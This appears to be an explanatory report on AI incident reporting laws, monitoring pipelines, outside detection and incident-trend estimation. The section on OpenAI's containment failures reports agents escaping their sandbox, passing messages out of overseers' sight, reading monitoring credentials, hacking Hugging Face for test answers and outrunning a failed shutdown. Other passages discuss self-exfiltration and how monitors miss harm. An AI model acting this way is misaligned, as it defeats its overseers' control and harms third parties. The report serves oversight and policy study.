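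Article 73 became applicable on 2 August 2026, but the most natural reading is that nobody has to report under it until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it is not directly delayed.

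Some systems will stay outside the reporting duty for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the requirements will apply to standalone systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A company could sell a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and probably have no duty to report its failures for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

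The Commission was also late with its guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* reported at the time that the final version should apply from August 2026, when the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice specifies how many days they have to do so. It also requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. To encourage candour, the signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

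#### The American states

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way but count the reporting deadline from different points. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. This gives a company that is reluctant to report a reason to investigate slowly, since it can say that it has discovered nothing until the investigation ends. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

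New York nearly adopted California's rule. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Talks seemed to stall before legislative leaders won a shorter deadline and a lower standard of proof. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that both are in the law that takes effect on 1 January.

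In all three states, a developer that finds that a critical safety incident puts someone in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The duty to report covers every frontier developer, but the fines in New York and Illinois apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

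#### China and South Korea

China's rules concern unlawful content more than accidents. The Future of Life Institute describes two sets of rules from 2023, one for generative AI and one for deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters media. Under both, a provider that finds unlawful or harmful AI-generated content must remove it and report to the authorities. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, so in this respect the threshold is far lower than in Europe or the United States. But the rules might not apply if a model gave a patient a dangerous dose of a lawful drug.

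China also has general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. They cover networks and the data on them, and set deadlines in hours instead of days. An incident at an AI service must be reported if it does enough damage and involves an attack, stolen data or a fault that takes the service offline. The rules don't cover a chatbot that works normally but gives harmful advice.

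South Korea's science ministry may learn of an incident from the risk-management results that developers of very large models must submit, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. That is correct for accidents and dangerous behaviour, and Illinois joined them in July. But if unlawful content also counts as an incident, the list should include China, which requires such content to be reported.

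### A stolen model

The definitions are easiest to compare using a case that is clearly dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a thief breaks into an American developer's servers and copies the weights of a frontier model also sold in Europe. The developer discovers the theft on 4 March. The thief can run the model on other computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the copy or switch it off.

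If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must report to the AI Office by 9 March. The Code counts "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. The glossary's definition includes copying by an "unauthorised actor".

A developer could still argue that it did not have to report a theft. The same glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over the Code's, and Article 3(49) does not mention theft. The developer could say that without a death, a disruption or another listed harm there was no serious incident, so the five-day reporting period never began. The AI Office could reply that losing sole control of a model worth billions is itself serious harm to property, and that the drafters would hardly have given theft its own deadline if they thought it wasn't reportable. The AI Office probably has the better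 case against a signatory of the Code, but against a developer that had not signed, it could rely only on the Act's definition.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, because all three laws count stolen weights only when death or bodily injury results. The 24-hour rule would not apply either, since it covers only critical safety incidents. A fall in the developer's market value, however large, would not count as property damage. A California Assembly committee analysis lists lost equity value among the exclusions, and the other two states have the same rule. Laws on data breaches or investor disclosure might require some announcement, but they have a different purpose.

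The answer could change if the model had copied itself out by deceiving the developer's monitoring. The clause on deception requires no injury, only a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer's duty to report could therefore depend on whether a thief or the model itself moved the weights to an outside server. There is some logic to this, because deceiving the developer is alarming behavior in a model, while a theft shows only that security was poor. But a copy in a criminal's hands may be just as dangerous to the public.

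The voluntary definitions classify the theft differently. The AI Incident Database could list it as a near harm, and the AIAAIC Repository could do so once the theft became public. Under the OECD's definition, it would be a hazard. But if the thief had used an AI agent to break in, the theft would be an incident, because the use of AI would have led to a violation of intellectual property rights.

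Now suppose that on 30 April the thief uses the copy to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. On 30 May investigators trace the attack to the stolen model and tell the developer. Because the theft has now resulted in bodily injury, the developer must report it by 2 June in New York and Illinois and by 14 June in California, 97 days after the European deadline. These dates assume that somebody identifies the model, which could be difficult because the thief has good reason to hide it.

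The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state dropped the clause on theft when it adopted California's definition.

### How broad should a definition be?

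The best argument for narrow definitions is that a company should be able to tell whether it is breaking the law. It is usually clear whether someone has died or been injured, even if the cause is uncertain. "Could have caused harm" is much vaguer, because almost any wrong answer from a medical chatbot could have hurt someone. Faced with fines in the millions, some companies would report far more than the law required, and others would hire lawyers to argue that their incidents didn't qualify.

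The other difficulty is the volume of reports. In the earlier example, the electricity supplier's agent issued 48 wrongful disconnection orders a year, of which staff caught about 43. Serious harm followed about once every 42 years. If 1,000 companies ran similar agents, a regulator that asked only about serious harm would receive about 24 reports a year. Asking about near misses as well would add about 43,000. A team of ten analysts would each have to read roughly 20 reports per working day, most of them about the same few mistakes.

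The same figures support a broad definition of an incident. A single supplier that learned only from serious harm would wait decades for its first case, while its 43 near misses a year could show which payment records the agent misreads. Near misses also come before serious accidents, as the near miss at Davis-Besse came before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Lawmakers can use different definitions for different purposes. They can require reports of a short list of events under threat of fines, and collect ordinary near misses voluntarily and in confidence, as American aviation does. The Code of Practice moves slightly in this direction by asking signatories to include any related pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident. If no serious incident follows, the AI Office doesn't learn of the near misses this way.

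The short list can include some events that come before harm. California's clause on deception already does this, and the theft of model weights is an even better candidate. Thefts of complete frontier models should be rare enough that reports of them wouldn't overwhelm anyone, and a developer that has confirmed one would have little doubt about what happened. A clause on weight theft would need careful limits, because "unauthorised access" alone could include a contractor who kept the wrong permissions for an afternoon. Requiring a report only once someone has copied enough of the weights to run the model would exclude most of those cases.

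## How developers and operators detect incidents in their own systems

A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and under most of the new laws the time limit for reporting starts when it learns of one. Large AI developers use several layers of checks to find incidents. Fast automatic checks that need little computing power cover every exchange between a user and a model. Slower checks that need more computing power cover the suspicious exchanges, and people see only a tiny fraction of the total.

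### From the log to the human reviewer

Detecting and investigating incidents depends on the log, a stored record of what users asked, what the system answered and what actions it took. A good log also records the information the system read. For example, the electricity supplier's billing agent ordered a disconnection on a Sunday because a payment had not yet reached the records. An investigator who opened the account on Tuesday would find a paid bill and no reason for the order, unless the log included the balance the agent read on Sunday. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators also need a record of what people changed, such as the agent's permissions or the rules for approving its orders.

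During an exchange, small AI models called classifiers score the user's message and the system's answer for signs of harm, and can block either one. They have to decide almost instantly, so they tend to miss harm that depends on context. For example, "How long does a ventilator run on its battery?" is an ordinary question from a carer, but alarming from somebody who has just asked how to cut off a neighbour's power.

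Slower analysis can take that context into account. The filters pass flagged exchanges to a larger model, which may read the whole conversation and spend minutes on each exchange. OpenAI goes further with the AI agents its own staff use. According to AINews, its GPT-5.4 model reads the full record of every session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. The system assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end and alerts security staff to possible problems.

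Reading whole sessions matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company paused access and began monitoring complete sequences of actions before it restored access for some users.

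Other programs run less often and search the stored logs for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as one person spreading a dangerous request across ten accounts. The electricity supplier could compare each month's disconnection orders with payments that arrived later, and would soon notice that many of its errors happened at weekends.

Human triage comes last. Reviewers decide whether an alarm is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it.

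Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six of the policies explicitly mention monitoring what the developer's models produce, while the other five are vague about it. About half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The developers may do more than their published policies describe.

### What the rules ask for

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they are put into use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Providers must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly from deployers, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Other articles require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the duty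 to report serious incidents, these requirements will have little practical effect before December 2027.

The Act requires monitoring in proportion to the risk and lets the provider choose the method. For the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission's Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories must consider a list of example methods, including collecting users' feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to users. They must also look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The Code mentions filtering inputs and outputs only as an example of a safeguard.

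According to the Code, information about the events that led to an incident is often scattered, and systems may have overwritten it by the time the company finds out. Signatories must therefore track relevant information before any incident occurs, and keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

NIST's voluntary framework calls for organisations to monitor how an AI system behaves in production. It also calls for a plan that covers user feedback, appeals against the system's decisions, incident response and taking the system out of service.

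None of the three texts sets a minimum share of incidents a company must catch, or a maximum time for noticing one. A provider could comply with a monitoring system that misses most of the incidents that matter, as long as its written plan looked reasonable. A fixed target would be hard to enforce, though, because nobody can count the incidents a company has missed.

### Why most alarms are false

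Suppose a chatbot handles ten million exchanges a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its fast filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

Of the 10 million exchanges a day, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges, or about 10,000. The company therefore gets about 10,100 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in 100 are real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the company needs 63 reviewers working eight hours a day, and they will spend almost all their time on harmless exchanges.

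The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, s is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. When p is much smaller than f, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, however high s is. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, about half of the same filter's flags would be correct. A filter that works well against common insults may therefore be almost useless for detecting rare catastrophes.

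Slower analysis by a larger model makes the number of alarms manageable. Suppose the larger model correctly confirms 95% of the real alarms it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Confirmed by slower analysis | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

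Two people could review the remaining 190 alarms in a little over half a day. The larger model also processed only about 10,100 exchanges instead of ten million, which is why developers arrange the checks in this order.

These results rest on the optimistic assumption that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the filter wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the larger model may well do the same. If the larger model dismissed only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the remaining alarms would be real.

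Each layer also misses some real cases. In this example, ten harmful exchanges a day get past one layer or the other, or 3,650 a year. Staff would be unlikely to find them by reading random samples. About five of the ten million exchanges that the filter lets through each day are harmful, so a daily sample of 10,000 would include one roughly every 200 days. A periodic review therefore has to search for something specific, such as accounts that have set off the filter before.

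A determined attacker can also try again. If the filter catches each attempt 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The company can prevent this by acting on the early alarms, but it first has to pick them out from 10,000 others.

### What companies' own data show

The figure of 38.3% that Sidhu and colleagues cite for incidents reported by people comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that the company recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to GPT models. It compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services, of which people had reported only 13.7%.

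The AI services relied on people to report incidents partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect that a server has stopped responding but may miss nonsensical answers, which users often reported. Incidents that people reported took longer to resolve and more often went to the wrong team first.

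The monitors also raised more false alarms for AI services, 11.0% of the total against 3.8% for other services. Even 11.0% is far lower than the 99% in the chatbot example, partly because a failed request is easier to define and recognise than a harmful conversation. Microsoft's monitors can also judge many requests together. One raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour, whereas a single harmful conversation may be serious enough to need attention.

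The 38.3% figure is limited evidence about harm to people, because about half of the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely involved poor performance and another 36% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including cases where a content filter failed and let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and its monitors have probably improved since. The figure also covers only detected incidents. If people and monitors both missed others, the monitors caught a smaller share than the data show.

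Developers have also tried to measure how often conversations show signs of a mental health crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts this at around 500,000 people and describes the figure as including suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI gave a separate figure of 0.15% for users whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.

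OpenAI itself warned that estimates this small are sensitive to measurement error. If the true rate were 0.07% and OpenAI had counted everything flagged by the filter in the chatbot example, it would have reported about 0.17%, because false alarms would outnumber real cases. To tell which signs of crisis were incidents, OpenAI would also have to examine whether ChatGPT's answers had helped people or made them worse, because many of them would have been unwell without it.

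Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against those values. According to Gomez and colleagues, the study found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on complaints and ratings would probably miss them.

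The two companies' figures can't be compared, because OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different things. Gomez and colleagues want developers to agree on common categories and watch for abnormal changes in their rates, as banks do with fraud losses. This would suit harms that are always present at a low level, because an alert for each case would mean constant alerts.

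### How OpenAI's containment failures came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that people at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier.

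During training in May, agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff on call traced the activity to agents using that message board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop.

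On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the software service. The security team fixed the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an alarm about unusual use of credentials prompted OpenAI to investigate. It connected the two events on 20 July, almost eight weeks after the sighting in late May. As in Moffatt's case, the victim knew something was wrong before the company responsible for the AI did.

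Part of the problem was that OpenAI did not run its existing monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. It later calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse against something new. Article 72 would not have required OpenAI to monitor these tests, because post-market monitoring begins only when a system goes on the market.

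Staff saw several of the signals but did not treat them as urgent, so better sensors alone would not have been enough. Agents had also been posting on an outside wiki since 24 May, and its moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had classed the behaviour as a research matter instead of a security one, and quotes the company as saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". A researcher may reasonably want to study a misbehaving agent that a security team would want to stop.

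OpenAI first responded by pausing research use of its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

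The new monitoring is layered. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For Astra, which is more capable, the monitoring covers all tool use.

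The change in the burden of proof may matter more. For the most serious alarms, the system now pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the system had ranked that alarm as serious enough, the new rule would have meant pausing the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

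The next failure came on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. This time the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

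OpenAI stopped the run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough. The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If it works as described, deciding to give the order will again be the slowest step.

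OpenAI has published more about its failures than most companies have, so those failures may look more unusual than they are. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into real systems during pre-release tests.

### What monitoring costs and what it misses

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that spent $100 million on running models in training and tests would pay about $20 million more to monitor them. A leading developer can afford that, but the expense is a reason not to monitor tests that seem safe. OpenAI did not use this kind of monitoring in its July tests.

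Privacy is a harder problem, because the most useful logs are also the most intrusive. To find out whether a disconnection endangered anyone, the electricity supplier would need to record which customers have ventilators at home, which is sensitive health information. The supplier could remove names from the logs, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from supposedly anonymous data. Deleting records early protects customers from such attacks but may destroy evidence a customer needs to prove a wrongful disconnection. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine logs after a fixed period and keep those connected with a complaint or an alarm, with tighter limits on who can access them.

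Too many alarms can make monitoring worse. Reviewers who have dismissed 99 false alarms are likely to look less carefully at the hundredth. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would also be hard to follow if the most serious alarms came every hour, since each could interrupt expensive work. Staff would then have a strong reason to raise the threshold, and some real incidents would fall below it. It makes sense to reserve the automatic pause for a few kinds of event that are dangerous and easy to recognise, such as a model reaching the internet when it should have no connection.

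Monitoring systems need to run where the models cannot reach them, because an agent with access might be able to interfere with detection. Axios reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Other harms happen outside the developer's view. The company that trained the model behind the supplier's billing agent may see a request and an answer, and the supplier sees a disconnection order, but only the household knows that the ventilator has stopped. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem for weapons, where a developer may see its model give dangerous help but never learn what the user did with it. With open-weight models, the developer may not even see the request, because people can run them on their own computers.

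Sharing information between companies would fill some of these gaps, but customers would have to pass on what they know, and developers would have to be able to match it to a model. Of the 11 developers that Sidhu and colleagues compared, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways of tracking their models' outputs once customers were using the models. NVIDIA's method is to watermark the outputs. A watermark can show which model made a fake video, but only after someone has found the video.

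## How incidents are detected from outside

Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. Because outsiders may suffer the harm, read about it or look for it, they can catch incidents that a developer misses. But they seldom know how many people use a system, so they cannot tell whether more reports mean more danger.

### Databases built from news

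The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named contributors had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to read about, although some run keyword searches or use translation software to find cases in other languages. Editors then check that the article describes a distinct incident and file all coverage of it under one title. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database also has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

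The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its cases automatically. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. When the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

Double counting explains part of that difference. The monitor groups articles within a moving window of four days, so a death in March and the family's lawsuit in June can be counted as two incidents. It also includes trend stories that describe no particular event. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people edit it, but its coverage depends heavily on what about a hundred people happen to read. Neither collection can include a case until someone has published something about it.

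### Complaints and security research

The people harmed by an AI system are sometimes the only ones who can detect the harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this is especially true when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Victims' reports may be bug reports, calls to the police or stories in the press. If the electricity supplier's agent cut off a household by mistake, the household would know at once and would probably ring the supplier. But if a hiring tool marked down a job applicant for being 58, the applicant would see only a rejection letter and would have little reason to complain about AI.

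Security researchers look for faults before anyone complains. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz could not tell from outside whether anyone else had already copied the database, because only DeepSeek's own records could show that.

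Outside researchers also take a legal risk, because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that reveals such faults. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that protect outside evaluators from legal action for testing in good faith, along with clear protection for whistleblowers.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see things that never leave the company, such as a test result that managers played down or an alarm that staff ignored. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

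On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further detail.

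In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

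Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and she opened a sensitive email by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes, according to the letter. The three also deny leaking information about a new model architecture to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

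Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published which policies the researchers broke or what information was at stake. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in the dispute. They acknowledge that Balesni shared edited material with outsiders and that Wang opened the email, which partly supports OpenAI. But they also write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. If so, those policies may not have been as clear as OpenAI said.

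Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage its staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who has information for METR now knows that a colleague lost his job after such conversations, but not what he did wrong. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and this guidance would help whichever account is true. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

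### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who tests only a finished model learns little about what happened while the company was building it. On 26 June 2026, fifteen days before the Hugging Face break-in, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI had let METR use the model remotely and read its written reasoning, and had answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. When the evaluation came out, an OpenAI team had known about the agents' message board for about a month.

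Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. It therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the dates of the incident support its argument.

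Anthropic was the first of the two companies to admit such a team. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company explains that it cannot make all its safety information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

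OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

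In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

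Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This term deserves copying because it lets readers distinguish an evaluator who looked and found nothing from one who could not look. But all these evaluators work at a company's invitation, and they see only what happens inside it.

### Why a rising count can mislead

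The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that people report

Suppose AI billing agents handle 5 million customer accounts one year, and a regulator receives 100 complaints about them. The next year they handle 20 million accounts, and the regulator receives 300 complaints. Complaints have tripled, but use has quadrupled, so complaints per million accounts have fallen from 20 to 15, a drop of 25%.

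This does not yet show that the agents have become safer, because people's willingness to complain may also have changed. If 2% of harmed customers complained in the first year, the 100 complaints represented 5,000 harmed customers, or 1,000 per million accounts. The table shows what the 300 complaints in the second year could mean.

| Share of harmed customers who complain in year two | Customers harmed | Harmed per million accounts | Change in harm per account |
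|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 1,500 | Up 50% |
| 2%, as in year one | 15,000 | 750 | Down 25% |
| 4% | 7,500 | 375 | Down 62.5% |

A frightening news story might easily double the share of customers who complain, and a complaints form that is hard to find might halve it. The agents could therefore have become much safer or much more dangerous. In all three cases the total number of harmed customers went up, which may matter more to a regulator than the rate.

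### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for making such comparisons with public data. It borrows from epidemiologists, who also have to study harm in populations of unknown size using incomplete reports.

An analyst begins with a precise question in four parts, which the researchers abbreviate as SORT. The subject is who or what is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to harm, the risk event is the harm to count, and the timeframe is the period covered. For the billing agents, the question might be how many wrongful disconnections happen per year among household accounts that an AI agent handles. The question excludes overcharging and rude answers, so two analysts who use it should at least be counting the same thing.

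The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the amount of exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm, in each of two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four evidence tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the figure directly, as crash filings do for self-driving cars.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

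The final result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate used to produce it. Incident databases mostly provide a minimum for the true harm, which cannot be lower than the harm they have correctly recorded.

Finally, the analyst divides harm by exposure and classifies the trend.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs measures for those still at risk |
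| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating: needs continued monitoring | Receding: may need nothing more |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat to show a clear direction, the result is "unclassifiable". In the billing agents example, the first row of the complaints table would be "escalating" and the other two "mitigating".

#### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main case is conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and in 2025.

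An initial search of the AI Incident Database found two matches for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad answers, and three were broad accounts of many conversations. In the OECD's monitor, American matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and broad accounts left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

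Almost none of these conversations reach the news unless somebody is physically hurt, so the raw counts in the databases could not show whether the problem had grown six or ten times worse.

No authoritative source gave the true numbers, so the researchers estimated them from partial data. They used OpenAI's user figures and its share of web traffic to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

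The share of conversations that went wrong was estimated from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The estimated rate of undesired answers was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. With these rates, the estimated number of harmful conversations was about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. The verdict was "mitigating", with medium confidence. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability was 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

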